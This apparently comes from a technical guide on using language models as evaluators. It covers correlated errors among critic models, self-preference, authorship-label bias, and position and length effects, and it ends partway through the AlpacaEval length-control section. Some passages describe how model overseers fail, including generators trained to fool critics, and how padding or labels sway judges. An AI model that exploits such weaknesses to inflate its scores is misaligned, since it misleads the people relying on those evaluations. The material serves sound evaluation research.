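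All nine critics were wrong on the same 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When they were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. People also disagreed about many of the items, but that doesn't fully explain the shared errors. On the 179 items where at least 80% of the human labellers agreed, the nine critics were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes.

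The three most correlated pairs in Kohli's panel were all between models from different families, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro highest at 0.60. The two OpenAI models had a correlation of 0.44. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 critic configurations to check labels for online shopping, found more benefit from mixing families, with a correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. Even a correlation of 0.34 limits a panel to about three effective votes, however many members it has.

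Newer critics make fewer mistakes but share more of them. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs from RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with known preferences. Each model picked the preferred answer in 91% to 93% of pairs. The correlation between their errors was 0.56 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.68). The interval is wide because there were few errors to compare.

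| Panel | Critics | Mean error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, sentence inference | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE*, shopping labels | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues, small open models with two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

The correlation can be even higher when models predict events. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Some correlation is unavoidable, since every forecaster misses an unexpected outcome, but the paper puts the usual correlation between human forecasters' errors at 0.1 to 0.3.

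### Better models make more similar mistakes

Language models also tend to make the same mistakes when they answer multiple-choice questions instead of judging. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong. Among 71 models on the HELM leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, it was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

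On HELM, agreement between two models was 2.2 points higher when they shared a developer, and 5.5 points higher for each increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both missed, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two models. Agreement that high is a reason to suspect an undisclosed common origin.

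Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a similarity measure called CAPA that allows for accuracy:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models pick the same option, calculated from the probabilities they assign to each option. Expected agreement is the agreement that independent models with the same accuracies would have. For two models that are each right 80% of the time on four-option questions, expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3, or 0.653. If their observed agreement is 0.8, CAPA is 0.42.

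The researchers then had nine critics mark 39 models' written answers without a reference solution. Critics gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Models more similar to the critic also tend to be more accurate, so the researchers controlled for accuracy, which left correlations of 0.35 to 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama scored higher on the multiple-choice versions of the questions, by 51% to 41%. Unrelated models can also be similar, so excluding models from the critic's own family does not remove all the favouritism.

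This similarity limits how far models can oversee one another. A critic that relies on its own knowledge accepts wrong answers that match its own and rejects correct ones that don't. Kim and colleagues found that critics on HELM overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves and understated that of stronger ones. Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on labels from weaker ones and found that the stronger models improved less on tasks where the two were already similar.

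Across 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that similarity between models from different developers rose with their accuracy. This trend is unfavourable because people are likely to depend more on critics as generators' errors become harder to spot, and those may be the errors that critics share. The study doesn't establish why the errors converge, and its main measurements come from multiple-choice questions. Hossain and colleagues checked one possible cause, item difficulty. After they adjusted for how hard the items were for smaller models, the correlation between the leading models on RewardBench barely changed.

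### What a panel can still do

A panel can dilute a bias that only one member has. If one of three critics adds 6 points to answers from its own model family and the others add none, the panel's average score for those answers rises by 2 points.

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) made the original case for panels. It pooled three small models: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. On three sets of factual questions, the panel's kappa with human labels was 0.76, 0.91 and 0.87, compared with 0.63, 0.84 and 0.83 for GPT-4, and the panel cost less than a seventh as much as GPT-4. On questions that needed several steps of research, the gap between the panel's scores and human scores varied less across the models judged, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points, compared with 6.1 for GPT-3.5 alone.

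GPT-4's disadvantage came partly from its prompt. On the first set, telling it not to overthink raised its kappa from 0.63 to 0.73. Haiku alone also slightly beat the panel on the third set. Still, a panel protects against picking a poor critic when nobody knows which one is best. In Yang and colleagues' study, a different critic did best on each of LLMBar, PandaLM and Chatbot Arena. The *SynthAVE* panel beat all its members even though its votes were equivalent to only 2.6 independent ones, but Kohli's panel did worse than its best member on three of four datasets.

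A panel's membership can still bias its result. Awuni and colleagues compared panels in which one critic came from the same model family as one of the two candidates with panels balanced across four families. The outcome (a win for either candidate or a tie) differed in 18.5% of comparisons. A panel should not draw most of its members from one candidate's family.

The most accurate critics do not necessarily make the best panel. Li, Yu and Li (2026) found in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* that 32 models were worth about two votes when scored as right or wrong. They then took panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two members with models ranked between 15th and 32nd for accuracy. The new panels were 0.1 to 1.1 points more accurate because the models removed had largely duplicated one another. Finding such swaps requires human labels.

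### Estimating error correlation from a gold set

The calculation needs only a gold set that every critic has judged. For each critic, mark every verdict as right or wrong. If e₁ and e₂ are two critics' error rates, their error correlation is

(share both got wrong − e₁e₂) / √(e₁(1 − e₁) × e₂(1 − e₂))

Suppose two critics each misjudge 40 of 200 items, and 24 of those items are the same. If their errors were independent, they would share about eight. The correlation between their errors is (0.12 − 0.04) / 0.16, or 0.5. For a larger panel, the corresponding measure is the average correlation over all pairs.

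Hossain and colleagues recommend about 100 labelled items, while Kohli's estimates stabilized with around 200. But the number of errors matters more than the number of items. A critic that is right 92% of the time makes only about eight errors in 100 items, too few for a precise estimate. Resampling the items gives an interval that shows this uncertainty.

The same caution applies to significance tests, because ten critics' votes on 100 items are not 1,000 independent observations. Hossain and colleagues drew repeated samples of 100 answer pairs and tested whether their ten critics preferred the better answers. The result was significant in 79% of samples when they treated every vote as independent, and in 52% when they treated each pair as one observation.

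A low average correlation can also be misleading. The same researchers reversed the reference labels on pairs where critics with strong position bias had supported the rejected answer. The average correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, which made the panel look more independent, but its majority verdicts became less accurate. It helps to check which critics fail together, and to compare the panel with its best member on labelled items that were not used to choose either. Results on ordinary answers may also overstate how well a panel will judge answers from a generator trained against a critic, because such training can produce wrong answers that fool critics from three model families at once.

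### When a second critic is worth its cost

Two critics can't outvote each other, but their disagreements show a person where to look. With pass-or-fail verdicts and two critics that share an error rate e, disagreements expose first-critic errors on this share of all items:

(1 − ρ) × e × (1 − e)

For critics that are wrong 20% of the time, the results are as follows, assuming that the person who settles each disagreement is right.

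| Error correlation | Items sent to a person | Error rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 12% |
| 0.7 | 9.6% | 15.2% |
| 0.95 | 1.6% | 19.2% |

Whatever the correlation, the person finds one of the first critic's errors for every two disagreements checked, compared with one for every five items checked at random. A second critic therefore makes human checking more efficient, but at a correlation of 0.95, checking the disagreements misses almost all the errors.

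Low error correlation alone doesn't make a good second critic. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of leading models and small open models had an average correlation of only 0.07, but the small models were right only about 66% of the time. Their averages suggest that if a person reviewed every disagreement, pairing a 92% accurate critic with a small model would expose the first critic's errors on 4.4% of items, out of the 8% it gets wrong, but the person would have to review 35% of items. A second leading model, with a correlation of 0.56, would expose errors on 3.2% of items and require review of only 6.5%.

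If nobody will examine the disagreements between critics, the money may be better spent on more items than on a second critic. When two equally accurate critics have a correlation of 0.7, averaging them cuts the variance of the measured error rate by 15%, while doubling the number of items halves it. A second critic is still useful if the concern is a bias that only the first one has.

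## Hiding who produced the answer

A critic that knows who or what produced an answer may score it on the producer's reputation instead of its quality. Names, labels, filenames and other metadata can reveal the producer. Even without them, a critic can often infer the producer from the text.

### How authorship reaches a critic

| Channel | Example | How to remove it | How to test for a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
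| Explicit label | A line stating that a human expert wrote the answer | Call the answers A and B, assign the letters at random, and judge in a new conversation | Swap the labels on identical text |
| Filename and metadata | `Document_from_Claude.md`, an author's university, a date | Convert files to plain text and give them random names of the same form | Score the same file under several names |
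| Self-identification | An answer that mentions its developer | Search for model and developer names, and redact them in every system's answers | Search the final prompts, then ask the critic to guess the author |
| Style and content | Stock phrases, formatting, word choice, choice of points | Have an unrelated model rewrite the answers, which works only in part | Ask the critic to guess the author, and train a classifier to do the same |

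Evaluation software sometimes adds a label showing who produced the answer. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of self-refinement, where a model criticises and revises a draft that the software presents as the model's own work.

Removing model names from the prompt does not remove identifying clues from the answers. Dietrich (2026), in *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?*, notes that GPT-5.2 used the phrase "not verifiable as stated" throughout its analyses of political statements, and that Gemini models may mention that Google trained them. An evaluator who redacts such phrases should use the same placeholder for every system, because a placeholder that appears only in one system's answers would also identify that system.

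Style is harder to remove. Dietrich had four commercial models analyse the same political statements under the same instructions, then asked two models which of the four had written each anonymised text. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the four, was right 70.4% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, and 99.6% after seeing 40 labelled examples. Llama 3.3 70B, which was not one of the four, did no better than chance without examples and reached 38.7% with them. A small classifier trained for the task had an F1 score, which counts both missed and mistaken attributions, of 0.978 out of 1 on 24 new statements.

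Text can also reveal its human author. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026), Qwen2.5-72B correctly named the author of a scientific text on its first guess in 42% of trials, compared with 11% for human guessers.

### Testing for a leak

A label-swap test keeps the text fixed and changes only the label. In a pairwise version, the critic compares answers 1 and 2 with "human" on the first and "language model" on the second, then compares them again with the labels exchanged. The shift is

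(share of pairs where answer 1 wins with the "human" label) − (share where answer 1 wins with the "language model" label)

If answer 1 wins 58 of 100 pairs when it is labelled "human" and 42 when it has the other label, the shift is 16 points. This is a net figure, so if swapping the labels moves ten verdicts towards the human label and ten away from it, the shift is zero even though 20 verdicts changed. The evaluator should therefore also count the changed verdicts and compare that number with how many change when the same prompts are run again.

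In pointwise scoring, the critic scores the same text several times under each label. The number of scores needed per label, for a 90% chance of detecting a difference of Δ points, is about

2 × σ² × (1.96 + 1.28)² / Δ²

where σ is the standard deviation of the scores for one text. Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, measured σ at 0.536 in a pilot on a 10-point scale. Detecting a difference of 0.1 points then takes about 600 scores per label. It is better to spread them over many texts than to repeat a few, because the effect of a label can differ from one text to the next.

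A critic can be asked to guess who wrote an answer, but this needs a separate conversation so that the question does not influence its verdict. If the critic cannot guess, the text may still be identifiable. Li and colleagues' critics could not pick out the answers of their own student models, although a small classifier could. A correct guess does not prove bias either, since a critic may recognise an author and still judge the work fairly.

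### How much labels move scores

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, ran label-swap tests on six critics with 100 pairs of factual explanations from a dataset called ELI5 and 100 pairs of stories from LitBench. After each answer they added an invented statement about its origin. GPT-4o's verdicts shifted by these amounts, in percentage points:

| Preferred label over the other | Factual explanations | Stories |
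|---|---|---|
| Human expert over unknown source | 18 | – |
| Human over unknown source | 7 | 14 |
| Human over language model | 6 | 16 |
| Language model over unknown source | 4 | 4 |

The researchers conclude that critics rank sources in the order expert, human, language model, unknown. The best supported part of that order is the preference for humans over language models, which on the stories ranged from 7 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 45 for Gemma 3 27B. The evidence for ranking unknown sources last is a net change of two to four verdicts in 100 from two critics, and the evidence for ranking experts first comes from GPT-4o alone.

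The critics also wrote a short reason for each verdict, but none mentioned the source label in more than 2% of its reasons. Similarly, Claude 3 Haiku's choices between stories shifted by 71 points towards the one labelled 2025 over the one labelled 1950, and its reasons never mentioned the date. Reading a critic's explanations is therefore a poor way to look for label bias. A critic could also mention a label and still be influenced by it. Qwen3 235B mentioned the date in 57% of its reasons on the factual questions, and its verdicts still shifted by 32 points.

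Rounded scores can hide an effect as well. Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025), in *Justice in Judgment*, had nine models review 252 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, changing only the details of an invented author. For the papers that the conference had accepted, Ministral 8B gave the same whole-number rating in 94.2% of comparisons between a highly ranked and a lower-ranked university. The researchers then calculated an expected rating from the probability the model assigned to each number:

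expected rating = Σ r × P(r)

On that measure, the highly ranked university scored higher in 68.6% of comparisons and lower in 26.6%. Even a difference of 0.01 points counts, so the percentages show the direction of the difference but little about its size. They matter most for papers near the acceptance threshold and for systems that use the expected rating as their score.

Chae and colleagues tested the labels "your own" and "another language model" without naming any model. Their critics judged sets of story constraints rather than ordinary prose. Each constraint was one sentence describing an event, character, setting or style. Ten models each chose sets of 20 constraints from a fixed list of 200, and the same ten models then scored the sets on a seven-point scale. For each critic, the researchers found 40 pairs in which it had given nearly equal scores to one of its own sets and one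 from another model. They then showed the critic each set under both labels.

Critics scored sets labelled "your own" 0.43 points higher than sets labelled "another language model", whichever model had chosen them. The true source changed scores by only 0.02 points, which was not significant. Compared with their scores for unlabelled sets, six of the ten critics gave higher scores under the "your own" label and lower scores under the "another language model" label. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised their scores, GPT-5.5 only lowered them, and Llama 4 Maverick lowered them under both labels.

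When the researchers repeated the test on research proposals, the "your own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points out of 10 and novelty scores by 0.24, but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12. A single correction for labels would therefore be wrong for some criteria.

Popov's filename experiment shows that an average can also conceal large effects on single documents. He gave four of his own texts six filenames each: one neutral, two with human names and three with chatbot names. Three critics each scored every version 152 times, for a total of 10,944 scores. Replacing a rival chatbot's name in the filename with one from the critic's own family changed the average score by −0.04 points for GPT-6.1 Sol, −0.10 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and +0.05 for Gemini 4 Argon.

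Those averages mask larger effects on individual texts. Claude's own-family effect was −0.56 on a book extract and +0.75 on an exam answer. Its scores for the same text under two different filenames differed by as much as 0.85 points. By comparison, its average scores for the best and worst of the four texts differed by 1.9 points. In a second experiment with 90 texts written by language models, consistent preferences for particular labels accounted for only about 18% of the variation that labels caused in Claude's scores. The rest depended on the text. For the other two critics, the consistent share was about 63%.

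How the file reaches the critic also matters. Popov had to put the filename in the prompt, where a Claude label raised Claude's score for the exam answer from 3.56 to 4.25. In a small follow-up with uploaded files, the score fell from 4.77 to 4.49 with the same label. A leak test should therefore use the same software and delivery method as the real evaluation.

Popov's critics also tended to score a text higher with a person's name in the filename than with a neutral filename. Removing the labels from only some systems' outputs can therefore create a bias, so every candidate should have the same kind of neutral name.

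### Self-preference with the names hidden

If labels were the main cause of self-preference, hiding them would remove most of it. Two studies from 2026 appear to reach conflicting conclusions about what self-preference remains after labels are hidden.

Chae and colleagues found almost no self-preference in their unlabelled test, in which ten critics scored 300 sets of constraints three times each. Seven critics gave their own sets higher average scores, but some models had chosen better sets. After adjusting for the strength of each chooser and the strictness of each critic, and leaving out two critics that gave nearly every set the same marks, the researchers estimated self-preference at 0.003 points, with a 95% interval of −0.05 to +0.06.

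Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, found a large effect in medicine. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen each answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each then ranked all eight unlabelled answers. The measure of self-preference was

average rank from the seven other critics − rank from the answer's own model

If the other critics place an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it places it second, the result is +2. All eight critics favoured their own answers, by 1.22 positions on average, ranging from 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

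The same critics then ranked the answers to 200 of the questions with every author's name visible. Hiding the names did not reduce self-preference, which was 1.24 positions with the names hidden and 1.15 with them shown. The difference of 0.09 positions is about 8% of the effect. For individual critics, only the change for Claude Opus 5 remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

In Popov's second experiment, which fits the medical result better, the text itself affected scores much more than the filename did. Under a neutral filename, GPT-6.1 Sol scored its own family's texts 0.34 points higher than its general strictness and the writer's general quality predicted. Gemini 4 Argon scored its family's texts 0.55 points higher than predicted, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored its family's 0.28 points lower. On those same texts, a filename naming the critic's own family instead of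 a rival raised GPT's scores by 0.02 points and Gemini's by 0.16, and had no detectable effect on Claude's.

Part of the conflict comes from averaging. When Chae and colleagues kept all ten critics and allowed each its own degree of bias, the average bias was still not significant, but it varied widely between critics, with a standard deviation of 0.41 to 0.63 points depending on the criterion. Some may have favoured their own sets while others marked theirs down. The medical study has a different weakness. It lacks doctors' verdicts on the answers, and a critic that ranks its own answer higher than the other critics do may occasionally be right.

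### Does style explain the difference?

The medical answers are prose in the style of the model that wrote them, while the story constraints had the same wording whoever chose them. If critics favour their own style, self-preference should appear with the medical answers but not with the story constraints. The studies also differ in their tasks, critics and measures, so comparing them can't confirm this explanation. An experiment that changes only the style is a better test.

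Mahbub and Feng (2025) ran such an experiment in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, using multiple-choice questions about long passages. Each answer consisted of a chosen option and a short reason. They examined cases where the critic's own answer was wrong and the other model's was right. A third model replaced two words in the critic's answer with synonyms, and the critic then judged the pair again. The table gives results for four of the nine critics.

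| Critic | Correctly chose the rival: original | After two synonyms | Recognised its own answer: original | After two synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% | 33.5% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3% | 31.4% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% | 46.2% | 42.8% |

The synonyms helped every critic in the table, but three of the four still chose their own wrong answer about two-thirds of the time. Mistral Small improved most even though it had rarely recognised its own answers, so recognition, at least as critics report it, can't be the whole mechanism.

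Worse writing doesn't seem to explain the change. Critics reacted much less to the same edits when judging two other models, and human raters found the original and edited answers equally good in a test of 500 examples. With the edits, overall accuracy, including on questions the critic itself had answered correctly, rose for six of the nine critics and fell for three. The changes ranged from −2.8 points for DeepSeek-V3 to +5.4 for Llama 3.1 8B.

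Mahbub and Feng then tried to remove the difference in style altogether by having the critic paraphrase its rival's answer. Both answers now had the critic's style, yet the critic became better at recognizing its own and more likely to prefer it wrongly. They argue that, with no style to go by, the critic chose the answer it agreed with. To test this, they attached the critic's own written reason to the rival's correct option. The three stronger critics became more likely to choose that option, which suggests that style and agreement both influence the verdict.

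A critic that agrees with a wrong answer may have misread the passage rather than shown favouritism. When Roytburg and colleagues re-ran this set-up with their control for hard questions, only one of three critics, Llama 4 Scout, still showed a positive self-preference, at 6.5 points. The other two, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, chose their own wrong answers less often than other models' wrong answers. Much of what looked like self-preference in those two was ordinary error, which blinding cannot correct.

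Whether self-preference returns may also depend on which model rewrites the answers. Mahbub and Feng's critic rewrote only its rival's answer, which could have weakened that answer or changed its content. In Li and colleagues' experiment, a separate model rewrote both students' answers, and the bias fell by about half.

Style therefore explains only part of the difference between the medical and story studies, because the sets of constraints still reflected the preferences of the models that chose them. A simple classifier identified which of the ten models had chosen a set 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. If agreement alone produced self-preference, critics would have favoured their own sets, but on average they did not. Choosing story elements may involve weaker convictions than answering a medical question, but neither study tests that.

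### What to hide, and what to rewrite

Hiding the names of who produced the answers takes almost no effort and removes the names' effect, which can be large and hard to predict. It does not make a related critic independent, so the evaluator still needs a critic from an unrelated model family.

Rewriting answers is more useful as a check than as a standard step, because the rewritten text is no longer what the system produced. An evaluator can take a sample of items, have a model unrelated to any candidate rewrite all the answers, and score both versions. If the ranking changes, people should look at the items that caused the change. The rewriting model must preserve the substance. Mahbub and Feng, for example, re-ran each computer program they restyled on the available tests and discarded the 2% whose output had changed. For stories, speeches and advertising copy, neutralising the style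 would remove part of what the critic is supposed to judge.

### When the source is evidence

A critic needs provenance to answer some questions. To judge whether a news report is reliable, it needs to know who published it, and to judge whether medical guidance is current, it needs the date. The preference for the "expert" label is also reasonable for a reader who can't check the facts, but it is an error when the score is supposed to measure the answer alone.

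A critic can see the sources an answer cites without knowing who wrote the answer. Ansari and colleagues hid which model had written each medical answer but asked critics to score how authoritative the answer's supporting material was. In the refund example, the critic should see that the support agent's answer links to the company's official policy, but it doesn't need to know which model wrote the answer.

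When the author's identity matters, the evaluator can ask for two scores. The critic first judges the content without the name. In a second prompt, the evaluator gives the critic the verified source and asks how far to trust that source. Reporting the scores separately lets readers see how much of the result depends on reputation. The source information should have the same format for every candidate and come from records rather than the answer itself, since any system can claim that an expert wrote its text.

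## Removing the effects of order and length

An evaluator can delete a model's name from the prompt but can't hide order or length, because one of two answers has to come first and every answer has some length. The evaluator therefore has to cancel the effects of order and length. Order is easier to handle because it has nothing to do with quality, whereas an answer may be long because it is thorough.

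### How order enters a result

To see how position bias distorts a result, suppose a critic compares systems A and B on 100 prompts, once with A's answer first and once with B's. A wins 62 comparisons when it comes first and 44 when it comes second. These verdicts would produce those totals:

| Critic's choice over the two orders | Prompts |
|---|---|
| A both times | 42 |
| B both times | 36 |
| Whichever answer came first | 20 |
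| Whichever answer came second | 2 |

A's two totals differ by 18, so the verdict must have depended on order for at least 18 prompts. The actual number is 22, but it could have been as high as 94 with the same totals. The evaluator has to compare the two verdicts on each prompt to find the flip rate.

Net bias is different from the flip rate. The first answer won 118 of the 200 comparisons, or 59%, which is 9 points more than it would win with an unbiased critic. If the critic had favoured the first answer on 11 prompts and the second on another 11, the net bias would be zero, but the flip rate would still be 22%.

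### Three treatments for order

| Treatment | Critic calls | Result for A | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (A always first) | 100 | 62% | The whole bias |
| Random order | 100 | 53% on average | Chance imbalance, and single verdicts that depend on order |
| Both orders, averaged | 200 | 53% | No usable verdict on the 22 disputed prompts |
| Both orders, disagreements as ties | 200 | 42 wins, 36 losses, 22 ties | A choice about how to count ties |

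Random order removes the bias only on average. If A came first on 60 of the 100 prompts by chance, its expected score would be 54.8% instead of 53%. Putting each system first on exactly half of the prompts, chosen at random, prevents this imbalance without adding comparisons.

A fixed answer order can make a test meaningless. RewardBench lists the preferred answer first in every pair, so a critic that always chose the first answer would get a perfect score. Norman and colleagues randomised the order within each pair before testing their critics on the benchmark.

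Judging each prompt in both orders takes twice as many calls, and the extra calls may be better used on more prompts. In the example, judging 200 different prompts once each, with the answers in random order, would give a standard error of about 3.5 points, compared with 4.4 for both orders on 100 prompts. If only 100 prompts exist, judging them in both orders reduces the standard error from 5.0 to 4.4 and shows which verdicts to distrust.

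If each tie is worth half a win, counting disagreements as ties gives system A the same total as averaging, 42 + 22/2 = 53. Dropping the ties gives A 42 of 78 decided prompts, or 53.8%. Treating the ties as failures gives A 42%, which makes the critic's inconsistency look like a weakness of A.

Soumik (2026) shows in *Judging the Judges* that the scoring of ties matters a lot. He tested five critics and counted every disagreement between the two orders as a tie. On 400 MT-Bench comparisons, where human labellers sometimes called ties themselves, Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with the labellers rose from 63.5% to 68.2%. On 200 tricky LLMBar pairs, where one answer is always better, all five critics lost accuracy, with GPT-4o falling from 73.4% to 62.3%.

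He therefore advises against swapping on material like LLMBar, but much of the loss comes from his scoring rule, which counts a tie as wrong whenever the label has a winner. When swapping the order reverses a critic's verdict, one of the two verdicts is right, so a single random order would get half credit on average, while a tie gets none. GPT-4o's loss of 11 points is what this rule would produce if order changed its verdict on about 22% of pairs. Giving ties half credit would restore the points, but the critic's verdicts on those pairs would still be uninformative.

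A better prompt can reduce ties. With a minimal prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 produced ties on 32.8% of the MT-Bench comparisons when Soumik combined the two orders. When the prompt also asked for rubric scores and step-by-step reasoning, ties fell to 12.5% and agreement with people rose from 58.8% to 69.5%.

A leaderboard with many systems can estimate the order effect in the same regression as the systems' strengths. *DIAL* (2026) does this with a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each system a strength and predicts each result from the difference between two strengths. In a simple version, the probability that A wins is σ(s + β) when A comes first and σ(s − β) when it comes second, where s is A's advantage and β is the order effect. The totals of 62 and 44 give s = 0.124 and β = 0.365. With β set to zero, the model predicts a win rate of 53.1% for A, close to the plain average. Separating the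 two effects requires both systems to appear often enough in both positions.

An evaluator can also balance the order of the score levels in a rubric. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* tests this by placing each level in each position equally often. With a five-point scale, this takes ten readings per answer. The evaluator can rotate the criteria in the same way when using one prompt to get several scores.

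### How much order affects current critics

In Norman and colleagues' study, net position bias on MT-Bench ranged from 0.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Newer and larger models were usually less biased, but GPT-5.4 had a bias of 8.3 points, compared with 5.3 for the older GPT-4.1 and 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6. These figures come from one prompt template with the models' reasoning switched off.

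The median flip rate was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, whose items are harder and have objectively correct answers. GPT-4o-mini's flip rate rose from 12.7% on MT-Bench to 38.0% on JudgeBench, but the rates for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were about 40% lower on JudgeBench. Yang and colleagues found that on LLMBar, reversing the order changed 32.0% of verdicts for the smallest Qwen3 model and 14.7% for MiniMax-M2.7.

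Shi, Ma and Vosoughi (2024) found that swapping the order of two answers changes the verdict more often when the answers are closely matched, and that prompt length has little influence. LechMazur (2026), who publishes model benchmarks online, had models compare two lightly edited versions of the same story. The median model reversed 45% of its decisive verdicts when the order changed, and GPT-5.4 reversed 66%. Some of those versions may have been equally good, in which case neither choice was wrong. But two successive versions of a product can be just as hard to separate, so order could easily decide which one wins. When Ayyagari compared two clearly unequal models, the same model won overall whichever answer came first.

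Small models can be far less stable than the medians suggest. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), reversing the order within each of 1,120 pairs made the verdicts inconsistent in 25.3% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% for Qwen3 4B and 76.2% for Llama 3 8B.

Even the direction of the bias can differ between tasks. GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026). In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used news summaries, order affected the same model's verdict on 329 pairs, and on 273 of them it chose whichever summary came second. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a net bias of only 4.1 points on MT-Bench, but order affected its verdict on 908 pairs of the news summaries. It chose whichever summary came second on 794 of those pairs and whichever came first on only one. Evaluators therefore have to measure the bias on the task and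 prompt they will use.

Balancing the order would stop Haiku's order bias from helping either system, but it wouldn't recover the information lost on those 794 pairs. With the order balanced, a critic that always chose the second answer would score any two systems 50–50, however different they were. So a high flip rate is a reason to change the prompt or the critic, even when the averaged score is unbiased.

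### Capping and matching lengths

A critic has to read an answer, so it can't avoid seeing how long the answer is. In the refund example, giving the date by which the money should arrive makes the answer longer and better, while repeating the apology only makes it longer. A good correction for length would remove the advantage an answer gets from repeating the apology but keep the advantage it gets from giving the date.

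The simplest way to control for length is to give every system the same word limit. This suits products that already have a limit, but otherwise it tests the systems under a condition their users will never impose. The limit belongs in the generator's instructions, because cutting off finished answers damages them. Ayyagari's cap of 2,048 tokens truncated some of the longer Arena-Hard answers, and he warns that the agreement he measured between critics on that benchmark is sensitive to those cuts.

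Matching leaves the answers unchanged and balances the comparison afterwards. One version, the length-balanced win rate, is the average of a system's win rate on prompts where its answer was longer than its opponent's and its win rate on prompts where its answer was shorter. Suppose a system wins 60% of the 90 prompts where its answer was longer and 40% of the 10 where it was shorter. Its raw win rate is 58% and its balanced win rate is 50%. Because just ten prompts determine half of the balanced rate, its standard error is about 8 points, compared with about 5 for the raw rate.

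### Padding probes

A padding probe adds text of no value to an answer and checks whether the critic prefers the padded answer. It measures the critic's bias but does not correct any system's score. Soumik built 50 pairs, each with a base answer and an expansion about 2.8 times as long. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the expansions without adding new facts. His score is the share of pairs where the critic preferred the longer answer minus the share where it preferred the shorter one.

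A critic that disliked all long answers would also pass the probe, so Soumik made 25 more pairs, matching full answers with versions cut to about 40% of their length. All five critics chose the full answer in at least 88% of these pairs, so they could recognise completeness.

The same five critics were among the 21 in Norman and colleagues' study, which measured the correlation between length and verdict on ordinary MT-Bench answers. Soumik also tested formatting, using pairs with the same content, one version in plain prose and the other in Markdown, which produces headings, bold text and bullet points.

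| Critic | Length correlation (Norman and colleagues) | Padding probe (Soumik) | Markdown over plain prose (Soumik) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0011 | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0025 | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0009 | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0031 | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0035 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Three critics clearly favoured padded answers, even though their scores had almost no correlation with length on ordinary answers. This bias matters most if developers can tune their systems against the critic's scores. The scores for GPT-4o and Claude are compatible with no bias, because the standard error with 50 pairs is up to 0.14. A Gemini model wrote the padding, so family preference may have raised the two Gemini scores, but it can't explain Llama's score.

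If no verdict was a tie, Llama's score means it chose the padded answer 72% of the time, compared with 91% for the two weaker critics in the 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues. The two tests used different padding, so comparing them gives only a rough idea of the improvement. Soumik's critics all date from 2024 or 2025.

### The length-controlled AlpacaEval regression

AlpacaEval 2 uses GPT-4 Turbo to compare a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of a fixed baseline, also GPT-4 Turbo. Its developers randomised the order of the two answers but at first did not correct for length, because people showed a similar preference for longer answers. Once it became a public leaderboard, models could therefore rise in the ranking by giving longer answers.

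Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, set out to estimate what the win rate would be if the model and the baseline wrote answers of equal length. They fitted a logistic regression to the critic's verdicts:

P(model beats baseline) = σ(model term + length term + prompt term)

- Model term: θ_m − θ_b, the general advantage of the evaluated model m over the baseline b.
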